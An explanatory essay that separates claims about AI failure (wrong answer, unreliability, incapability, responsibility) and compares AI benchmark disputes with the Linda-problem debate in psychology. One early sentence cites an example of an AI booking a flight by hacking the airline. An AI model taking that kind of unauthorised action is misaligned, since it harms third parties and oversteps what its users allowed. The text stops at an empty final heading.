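# When does a disputed AI output count as a failure?

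## What people claim when they say an AI system failed

When an AI system produces a bad result, people often disagree about whether it failed. Most of these disputes now concern large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce more text, and the chatbots and automated assistants that companies build on them. Critics treat the bad result as evidence about the technology. Defenders reply that the user asked badly, the test was unfair or the supposed right answer was wrong. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "failed" to make at least four different claims.

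An invented case contains all of these claims. A tenant must give sixty days' notice and asks a chatbot how many days there are from 3 March to 1 May. The chatbot answers 61. The tenant gives notice on 3 March, the landlord counts 59 days and charges another month's rent, and the tenant posts a screenshot online with the caption "AI can't even count". Somebody replies "bad prompt" and says the tenant should have told the chatbot to work month by month. Somebody else writes "works for me" and attaches a screenshot with the answer 59. "You would excuse anything," a frustrated friend of the tenant tells them both.

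### Four claims in one complaint

The narrowest claim is that the answer was wrong. It requires one output and a standard of correctness. The tenant's screenshot supplies the output, but the standard depends on how the days are counted. Subtracting one date from the other gives 59, counting both dates gives 60, and leaving both out gives 58. An answer of 61 is wrong by all three methods, but an answer of 60 would have been open to dispute. Some other bad results are hard to classify as wrong answers. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) distinguishes a plain error, such as giving second-quarter figures to someone who asked for the third quarter's, from fulfilling a request in a way nobody wanted, such as booking a flight by hacking the airline. The flight booking counts as a wrong answer only if the standard covers the means as well as the end.

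"Works for me" does nothing to this claim. A correct answer on another screen leaves the tenant's 61 exactly as wrong as it was.

People who call an AI system unreliable are claiming that it gives wrong answers too often for a particular use, under stated conditions. Neither screenshot shows how often the system is wrong. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Princeton researchers start from an engineering definition, on which a reliable item does its job "without failure" over a set period and in specified circumstances. They argue that a system that succeeds at a task 70% of the time does not reliably succeed at it. How many errors are too many depends on who checks the work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss agents, which are systems that take actions such as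 issuing refunds. They point out that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who approves each step, but unacceptable working alone.

The rate also depends on the question. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely-sounding sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models do much better, but a success rate for decoding still means little unless the kind of message is specified.

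The tenant's caption, "Can't even count", is a much stronger claim than either of these. The tenant is claiming that the model lacks the capability, so that it could not do the task even under favourable conditions, with a clear question and room to write out the working. "Works for me" is some evidence against this, because a model that couldn't count days would be unlikely to arrive at 59. It isn't conclusive, since a lucky guess would look the same on a screenshot.

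A model can be capable but unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and found that agents able to solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Over two years, accuracy had improved rapidly but reliability had improved only slightly. The study used two benchmarks and one software setup per benchmark, so the size of this gap may differ on other tasks. A less capable system can also be highly reliable within a narrow range of tasks.

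Responsibility is the claim that somebody must answer for the output, whether the maker of the model, the company that offers it to the public, or the user. *That's a Skill Issue*, a blog post on software design, centers on this kind of claim. People usually say "skill issue" to taunt someone who misuses a tool, but designers who put users first aim it at "the people who made this". The two camps can agree on every fact about what happened and still disagree about whose fault it was. A company that promised no errors might owe something for a rare one even if its system is excellent, and a user who ignored a plain warning might have to bear the loss even if the system is bad.

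### How the same question gets two answers

Both screenshots in the tenant's thread can be genuine. The prompt, the text that goes into the model, may have differed in more than the words each person typed, because people use a product and the model is only one part of it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary computer code that assembles the prompt, calls on tools such as a search engine and keeps track of earlier steps. One person's chatbot may have run a small program to subtract the dates while the other's produced a number straight away. Software developers can also reach a model through an API, an interface for programs, often without the search function, standing instructions and safeguards of the consumer product, so a test through the API can examine a system that no ordinary user encounters.

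An AI system's output can vary by chance even when everything else is equal. Models usually pick each next word with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary at a temperature of zero, for reasons such as the way a provider processes many users' requests together. The network also cautions that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. It advises evaluators to run several trials of each question.

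A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with a way of scoring the responses. Many benchmarks use an answer key and a grader that compares each response with the key. The grader may be a person, code that looks for an exact match, or another language model that follows a written marking scheme. Any of these can mark a good response wrong, so the network wants evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement on a sample.

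The right test conditions also depend on the claim. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do at its best should look for the prompts, tools and settings that suit it, which they call elicitation, because a result from a badly suited prompt would be weak evidence of that limit. Evaluators who want to know how a customer-service chatbot will behave need messages like those customers send. The tenant typed an ordinary question into an ordinary product, so the result is a small piece of evidence about ordinary use, but it shows little about the model's limits.

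### Competence and performance

Linguists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. People who know their language perfectly well still make false starts and change plan mid-sentence because their memory and attention are limited. A recording of their speech is therefore an unreliable guide to the grammar they know.

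Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without requiring a machine to know anything. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent by panicking. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), people who test AI models often ignore the difference and treat a model's score as proof that it has or lacks competence.

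Millière and Rathkopf use a grammar experiment by Hu and Frank as the machine version of the panicking student. One way to test whether a model is sensitive to subject-verb agreement is to show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better English. Another is to measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence. Measuring probabilities often gave better results. Some models had evidently learned the pattern, but asking them to judge the sentences hid what they had learned.

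A 2023 dispute over GPT-4 resembles the case of the cheating student. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 questions such as "Is 17077 prime?" and reported a large drop in performance. Many readers took this as proof that the model had deteriorated. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, and tried 500 composite numbers as well. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. Because the original test contained only primes, the March version scored high and the June version scored low, though neither had any real skill at the task. In a sample of its written-out reasoning, the March version listed the correct divisors to try but never divided by them.

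So the scores showed neither that the model had the ability at first nor that it later lost it. Users still had grounds to complain that the model was unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it is "little comfort" to a frustrated user to hear that a capability still exists but needs a new prompt, and that software built on a model may break when the model's behaviour changes.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a workable rule for how much a single failure should count against an ability. We can infer inability from a failure only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model's having the ability. The tenant's 61 has several such explanations, including the lack of any written working. Intuitions about people make the inference look stronger than it is, because anyone who can win a medal in a mathematics competition can also count the days to May. But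 the second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Safety* (2026), describes AI performance as "jagged", with gold-medal results on olympiad problems alongside failures at some seemingly simple tasks.

A determined defender of a model can nearly always find another explanation for a poor result. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles that models had solved as well as people do. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had run the original tests, answered that the shuffled version required counting letter positions, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Whether this answers the criticism depends on whether counting positions is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate skill that the test also requires,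 and more test scores of the same kind will not settle that.

Critics can also use Chomsky's distinction. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), competence requires success across a family of related problems, however large they become. Strong models did reasonably well on ordering problems up to a certain complexity but did not meet that requirement. On this view, a better score may mean only that a model solves more complex problems before it starts to fail.

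### Prompt blame, unfair tests and moving goalposts

Prompt blame is the defence that the user's wording, not the model, caused the bad output. Critics object to it. *Prompting is the Problem* (2026) complains that the blame has been "resting solely on the shoulders of end-users", and *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must* (2026) bans the word "just", as in telling someone to just use a better model or a prompting trick. But the wording can be at fault. If the tenant had left out the starting date, nobody could have answered. The defence is legitimate when the prompt omitted or misstated something that any competent answerer would have needed, and an evasion when a reasonable reader would have understood the question anyway.

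Pan (2026) outlines how the evasion works inside a company. Engineers blame nonsensical output on a "bad prompt", reword it and close the case within the hour. Two weeks later the same class of failure appears in another feature, because nobody had found the cause. Rewording a prompt until the right answer appears proves little, since someone who already knows the answer is 59 can keep trying until the system produces it. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results on another.

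A defender who correctly blames the prompt for a bad answer can still help the critic. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five rewordings of each task that kept its meaning, much as "end my plan" rewords "cancel my subscription". Models varied substantially in how well they handled the rewordings, and many handled broken tools better. If a harmless rewording can spoil an answer, blaming the prompt weakens the case that the model cannot do the task but strengthens the case that it is unreliable.

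The unfair-test argument blames a bad result on the test's design, format or grading. It is legitimate when the defect accounts for the lost marks, and an evasion when the failures persist after someone repairs the defect, or when nobody shows that the defect had any effect. In the programming test from their 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions, Chen, Zaharia and Zou checked only whether the output would run exactly as it stood, not whether the code itself was correct. The June version lost marks because it had begun to add other text around its code. The unfair-test argument is a fair objection to a claim about the model's programming ability, but a poor answer to a developer whose software runs the output directly.

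When people argue that the test was at fault, they are often right about some of the failures. τ-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer service, and Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, and that the agents' stated confidence matched their results better. The bad tasks had made the agents look worse than they were. But the agents were still inconsistent from run to run, and removing the bad tasks did not reliably improve this.

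Moving the goalposts means changing the standard of success or failure after seeing the result. *The Scotsman AI Fallacy* accuses enthusiasts of redefining "true AI" with every wave of criticism, while enthusiasts accuse critics of dropping each test as soon as a machine passes it. Changing the standard is legitimate when the result shows that the old test did not measure what people thought it did. It is an evasion when the only thing wrong with the old standard is that the other side met it. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor gave a legitimate reason to doubt GPT-4's passes in professional exams. On one coding benchmark, the model had perfect results on problems from before 5 September 2021 and none on later ones, which suggested that it had memorised the earlier answers. They could not be sure that it had also memorised answers to the legal and medical exams, so their evidence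 was a better reason to use a new test than to pass judgement on the old one.

The tenant's friend made this kind of accusation with "You would excuse anything". Nobody in the thread could prove or rebut it, because nobody had said beforehand what would count as a failure.

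## The Linda problem: the same dispute about human reasoning

Psychologists have had much the same argument about people, over a question that most respondents get wrong. One camp takes the answers as evidence of a flaw in human reasoning, and the other blames the question or the standard of correctness. Two of the opponents eventually agreed on a test and each predicted the result, which nobody in the tenant's thread did.

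In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply as a student about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia which of two statements was more probable: "Linda is a bank teller", or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Eighty-five percent chose the second.

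Probability theory rules that answer out, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The last term is never more than 1, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). This is the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for violations of it in a direct comparison.

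They thought that people had answered the easier question of how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, a shortcut they named the representativeness heuristic. Linda doesn't sound much like a bank teller, but she sounds a little more like a feminist one. When some students ranked statements about Linda by resemblance and others ranked them by probability, the average rankings were almost identical. When the experimenters dropped the personality sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule. People could evidently apply the rule, but something about the personality sketch led them away from it.

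### Fallacy or misunderstanding?

Tversky and Kahneman knew that a defender could blame the wording. Perhaps respondents took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case their answers broke no rule. They therefore tested several variants. When students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the first statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was also an active feminist, 57% did. When students had to choose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did best, with 36% favoring the feminist bank teller.

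The wording explained some of the errors, but not all of them. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, later found significantly fewer errors when people had a mild financial incentive, and far fewer when they could discuss the question, especially in groups of three. They concluded that the error might matter little in real economic decisions. That conclusion is about how unreliable people are in a particular setting, and it's compatible with 85% of students getting the original question wrong when working alone.

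Tversky and Kahneman also explained how to tell a fallacy from a misunderstanding. After a suitable explanation, people who have committed a fallacy should accept that they made a real error, that it was more than verbal, and that they should have known better. People who misunderstood will protest that they knew the right answer all along. Tversky and Kahneman wanted researchers to show "interpretive charity", but not to invent excuses that the respondents themselves would reject. In one example from their own work, they couldn't tell whether people had committed a fallacy or misunderstood. Most people had said that a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher, but they may have understood "teacher" as excluding physical education teachers.

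Their best evidence that the error was real came from doctors. Internists read about a patient with a blood clot in the lung and ranked possible symptoms by probability. The list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients, and partial paralysis together with the typical symptom of shortness of breath. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% ranked the combination as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. The instructions had reminded them that a patient could have several symptoms, and 60 of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question had understood this. In a discussion with another 24 physicians, nobody defended the answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

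The students are a harder case. One accepted the conjunction rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." That could be an excuse or an accurate report of how the student understood the task.

### Disputes over the standard

Some defenders of human reasoning thought that no experiment of this kind could show people to be irrational. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued this in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2012), two years before the 1983 article. In his view, the rules of good reasoning get their authority from ordinary people's considered intuitions, tidied into a consistent system. A psychologist who describes people's underlying competence, as Chomsky did for grammar, idealises from the same intuitions, so the competence cannot conflict with the rules. Any apparent error must come from a slip in performance,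 from ignorance of a technique that people have to learn, or from an experimenter who has applied the wrong rule.

Cohen published the argument before the Linda results appeared, so he can't be accused of changing his standard to fit them. But the argument leads to the same conclusion whether 5% or 95% of respondents break the rule. It defends a very general claim about competence, and the individual wrong answers are still wrong. A patient couldn't use it to find out how often doctors misjudge combinations of symptoms.

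The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) objected more specifically that most supposed errors of this sort do not violate probability theory. Some statisticians hold that probability is about how often something happens in a long series of cases, so it makes no sense to give a single event a probability. Linda either is a bank teller or isn't, so on this view the conjunction rule does not apply to her.

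Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, called this position "normative agnosticism". They pointed out that it would also excuse a speaker who gave an event a 99% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening. They added that most people consider it plainly true that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied with the example of a patient on the verge of death. A sensible person might say that this patient is more likely to die within a week, because they take the question to be comparing this week with the rest of the year.

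That is a good example, but it supports a different objection. It shows that a respondent may have understood the question in an unexpected way, which has no bearing on whether single events have probabilities. The single-event argument is weakest when people bet. A bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller wins only if a bet that she is a bank teller would also win, so it is a poor choice under any philosophy of probability.

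Gigerenzer's other complaint is stronger. He argued that Tversky and Kahneman had picked a rule first and then written a story around it, so a respondent could answer correctly without reading about Linda. He thought that sound reasoning starts with working out what the words mean in context. This version of the objection can be tested.

### What "probable" means in a conversation

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) did so in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, starting from the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners assume whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the sketch of Linda is useless for choosing between the two statements. A cooperative listener will therefore look for a meaning that makes the sketch useful, such as "plausible" or "to be expected on this evidence". Dictionaries list such meanings, and people who use one of them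 aren't judging mathematical probability.

Three predictions followed. People asked about probability would understand it non-mathematically and often break the rule, while people asked "how many?" would think of numbers and rarely break it. Replacing "probability" with "believability" would change little, and existing data from other researchers fitted this last prediction.

To test the first, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain the question to an imaginary foreigner who didn't know the word "probability". Fifteen had broken the rule. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 rule-breakers gave no mathematical paraphrase. In another experiment, some students first judged how typical a bank teller Linda was. They needed her description for that judgment, so they no longer had to interpret "probable" in a way that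 made the description relevant. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the effect so much larger.

These results support the idea that conversation shapes the answers, though the groups were small and the students gave their paraphrases only after answering. The most common paraphrase, "possibility", is also a problem for the defence, because it's hard to see how a feminist bank teller could be more possible than a bank teller.

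When people are asked how they understood the question, a charitable interpretation excuses only some of their errors. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people what they had taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean. Of the 32 who broke the rule, half had read something extra into the statement, such as that Linda was probably not a feminist, and half had understood it as the experimenters intended. Counting only those who understood it as intended lowers the error rate from 52% to 26%.

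The defence seems less convincing when it needs a new ambiguity for each problem. Tversky and Kahneman had also offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can never come up unless the shorter one does. With real money at stake, 65% chose the longer one. This problem has no character sketch and doesn't use the word "probable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer turned to a suggestion by Macdonald that the students might have thought only the number of reds and greens counted, not their order. In that case the longer option would be the better bet, at about 8% against 4% for one attempt. This may be right, but checking it would require asking the students. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group the argument for the shorter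 sequence, 76% found it correct.

In 1998, Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported that people who gave the standard answer to the Linda problem tended to have higher scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. If choosing the feminist bank teller came from a more intelligent reading of the question, one would expect the opposite. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* notes that the error is also linked to scores on a short test of whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. Neither finding settles the dispute. Students who do well on admission tests have had practice at spotting the mathematics problem in a story, which would help them guess what an experimenter wanted even if they reasoned no better than the others.

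### Asking "how many?"

Tversky and Kahneman themselves found a change of wording that removed most of the errors. They asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked how many out of 100 men instead, that share fell to 25%, and to 11% when respondents also first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

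Both camps accepted this effect but disagreed about its cause. Kahneman and Tversky thought that a definite number of people helps respondents picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that "how many" removes the ambiguity of "probable", and they designed versions of the Linda problem to separate the two explanations. When respondents were asked how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, only 13% broke the rule. The figure was similar (16%) when the problem left out the number 200 and described a single Linda. It rose to 67% when respondents were told about the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller. These results count against Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, although the version without the number still used the phrase "how many of these women", which encourages people to imagine a group.

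They also found that people break the rule less often when they estimate a number than when they rank the options. This explained roughly 30 points of the 70-percentage-point gap between the usual probability and frequency versions.

Kahneman and Tversky responded in 1996 with an experiment in which some people saw only one of the two options. They told Stanford students to suppose that 1,000 women fitted Linda's description. Of the students who estimated both groups, 64% followed the conjunction rule. But among students who saw only one option, the typical estimate was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for "bank tellers and active feminists". Asking for frequencies had therefore not removed the tendency, but had made it easier to catch when people saw both options. Gigerenzer replied that no student who saw only one option had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared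 this to denying that a trial can show one drug to be better than another because no patient took both.

Each side said the other had misdescribed its position. Kahneman and Tversky offered a "charitable interpretation" of Gigerenzer's view, that asking for frequencies sometimes reduces some illusions, and said they had never disagreed with it. Gigerenzer protested that he had never claimed frequencies remove every illusion, and had published models of when they would fail to. He also accused his opponents of having an explanation for any result, since they could attribute too little weight on background statistics to representativeness and too much to "anchoring" on the first number people saw. Kahneman and Tversky answered that they could measure resemblance separately and check whether it matched the probability rankings. They had done this for the Linda problem, so their account could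 have failed in at least that case.

### Two opponents design a test

Hertwig then found a new fault in the Stanford experiment. The phrase "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean people who are either, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only colleagues who are friends. In a Munich experiment, participants estimated how many of 1,000 women fitted each description. The average answer was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for the phrase with "and", but only 125 for a version with "who are" in place of "and". About 30% of those who saw the "and" version asked the experimenter which meaning to use.

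*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes how the two sides ran what they called an adversarial collaboration instead of exchanging more replies. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that the Stanford students had misread it. Hertwig proposed the clumsier but clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that it would eliminate the error. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the error would remain. Both expected the error to disappear with "who are". They agreed that each side could add one study after the first.

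Each participant saw only one version and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda it fitted. In the first experiment the questionnaire also asked about high school teachers. Hertwig designed the second, which had no other items. Kahneman designed the third, which had five other items and told people to rank all six before estimating. The average estimates were:

| Wording | First experiment | Second (Hertwig's) | Third (Kahneman's) |
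|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman's prediction about "and are" was correct in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's was correct in the second. Both were wrong about "who are" in the first. A parallel story about James, a rebellious dropout from a family of artists, produced no error in the first experiment with any wording. The collaborators explained this only afterwards, which gives some support to Gigerenzer's complaint that the theory did not specify when the effect would occur.

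The two men agreed that other items on the page encourage people to compare, and that comparing makes the error more likely, but they disagreed about what this meant. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity had mattered less in the first and third experiments than he had thought, but noticed that the estimate for "and are" had barely changed between the second and the third. The estimate for plain bank tellers had dropped instead, so an experimenter might be able to produce or remove the effect by choosing the other items. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" by the first and third experiments, and called the second a complete surprise. He suggested that people read an item more analytically when they see it alone. He admitted thinking of this after seeing the data, and named experiments that could refute it, such as repeating Hertwig's study with distracted participants.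 Neither man could be sure that the other items alone explained the change, because the first two experiments used students at Ohio State and the third used students at Berkeley.

They recommend stricter rules than they had managed to follow themselves. Opponents should say in advance which results would change their minds and how they would interpret unwelcome ones, and the arbiter should write this down so that nobody can misremember it later. The arbiter should also control the data and be free to publish if one side walks out. The method was not quite as new as they had believed. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke had earlier worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

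Tentori, Bonini and Osherson later tested how people understood "and". Most took it to mean both things at once, and many of these people still made the error. In 2021 Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues published *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a larger, preregistered repeat of the collaboration with 1,032 participants. As before, the effect appeared for Linda but not for James, and the results did not support the ambiguity explanation. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The new study compared wordings, so it does not explain why the other items on the page had made such a difference.

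## Simple questions and the charge of bad prompting

Critics of AI have often made their case with short, easy questions, and defenders have blamed the wording, as defenders of human reasoning did with the Linda problem. An early dispute concerned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. A user typed the beginning of a text and GPT-3 continued it, rather than replying as a chatbot would.

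### GPT-3 and the glass of juice

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on everyday situations. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In one, you pour yourself some cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit.

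In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". They also made a much bigger claim about what it lacks, saying that it learns correlations between words "and nothing more".

Marcus and Davis knew that somebody would blame the prompt. GPT-3 answered the juice question correctly when given a longer prompt, which explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and offered "dangerous" and "safe" as the two choices. Marcus and Davis replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to rely on GPT-3, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge.

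Marcus and Davis published their full results separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), which lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless", because they had written the questions to be hard and had thrown out any that got a reasonable answer from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game running on a version of GPT-3.

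Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts under two settings, one that always picked the likeliest continuation and one that allowed some randomness. For two of the six failures printed in the article, GPT-3 succeeded under the other setting. It had someone saw a door in half to get a dining table through a doorway, but under the second setting it had them take the table apart. It failed the juice question under both settings.

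The list also casts doubt on some of the successes. When the drinker added bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant instead of grape juice, GPT-3's most likely continuation put the drinker in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked all three answers correct. But in GPT-3's continuations the drinker came to harm whatever went into the glass. GPT-3 may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a suspicious drink, in which case these three answers were no better evidence of understanding than the grape juice answer.

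### "Whether any prompt works"

Gwern, in *GPT 3*, a long web page of experiments with the model, argued that most such failures are the tester's fault. Sampling, or collecting a model's outputs, can prove that the model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it, so what matters is "whether any prompt works". Gwern compared this to testing a child's IQ, because a child can easily get a low score on purpose but can hardly get a top score by accident. GPT-3 solved half of the questions that the game AI Dungeon had failed, so the game had been a poor stand-in for the model.

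The principle suits a system that continues text. A story about a man with a cold and a mystery drink could well end in his death, and nothing in it indicates that anyone wants a factual answer. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of questions that Marcus had used against GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. The new prompt introduced the physicist Stephen Hawking as someone who answers "clearly and correctly", even when the questions are silly. GPT-3 then answered all of Marcus's questions well, although the prompt contained none of the answers.

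Gwern was also right that successes are stronger evidence of ability than failures are of inability. A model will almost never get the product of two long numbers right unless it can multiply, but it may get the product wrong for many reasons even if it can. This holds only when a lucky guess is unlikely. On questions with two options, random guessing would get about half the answers right.

A success can also be evidence of a different ability from the one people assume. A LessWrong user reported that GPT-3 could often tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. With a modified prompt, he asked whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, an odd but meaningful question, and GPT-3 answered "Yo be real". Across his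 small set of questions, GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance, but not reliably.

The bigger problem is that somebody can always try another prompt. If one success proves an ability and no number of failures counts against it, a critic can never show that the ability is missing. Gwern did not go quite that far. He listed four faults to rule out before concluding that a model lacks an ability: too little context, poor prompting, the way the software splits words into pieces, and unlucky random choices. In one of his own tests, GPT-3 had to work out parity, which is either 0 or 1. The model's probabilities for the two answers stayed almost exactly equal however many examples he added, and he accepted that it showed no trace of learning.

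That suggests a version of the principle that critics could accept. Before testing, the two sides agree on how many prompts to try, what kinds, and how many times to run each. If all of them fail, inability becomes the best explanation until somebody produces a prompt that works. A defender can't dismiss the claim of inability just by imagining a better prompt. This procedure doesn't affect claims of unreliability.

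In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reran the article's six failures on a newer version of GPT-3 and, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, scored it 4.5 out of 6. In the new answers, the drinker took a sip to see whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste. The lawyer still wore the bathing suit but planned an apology, so Alexander gave that answer half a point.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that he had been describing a general weakness, so it mattered little whether the model still failed those particular questions. He also passed on Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only questions the old model got wrong, and so could find improvements but no deterioration. Davis had gone through the full set and found a smaller improvement, with some deterioration. Both replies are fair, but almost no retest could refute the first unless Marcus says which new questions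 would count.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had fixed the famous examples one by one. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes a question about Donald Trump's tweets that had once produced an invented link to the prices of corn and krill. The question now got the same sensible answer every time. Alexander had checked for such fixes by trying a similar new example alongside each old one, and found no sign of cheating. According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, OpenAI's next major model succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, so those failures were not permanent limits of the approach.

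### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's chatbot all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two camps on social media. One user wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test," referring to the test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Another blamed the question, writing, "Stupid and unclear example."

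Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, put the question to 53 of them in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026). He used the original wording with no other instructions and made each model choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive". He then ran each model ten more times. Five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 were never right.

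The stated reasons matter too. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single run by answering "drive", on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving therefore pollutes less. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but chose "walk" each time. The first answer was correct, but it would be odd to say that it successfully accounted for the need to bring the car.

IBM's Chris Hay thought the failing models were typically small or had extended reasoning switched off. The results for Grok 4.1 fit his view, since its reasoning version was right eight times out of ten and its non-reasoning version was never right. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, was right every time.

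Defenders also said that people would fail the question. Wunderlich had the data company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". He says that this beat 48 of the 53 models, but his own results show that it beat 46. Ten runs per model are also too few to distinguish a score of seven or eight from the human figure. It is also unclear why 28.5% of people chose "walk". They may have found the question unclear or tapped a button without reading it properly. Asking them how they understood it, as researchers did with the Linda problem, would help. The human figure is a useful comparison for claims that machines are uniquely stupid, but it doesn't make "walk" a better answer.

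### What a screenshot can show

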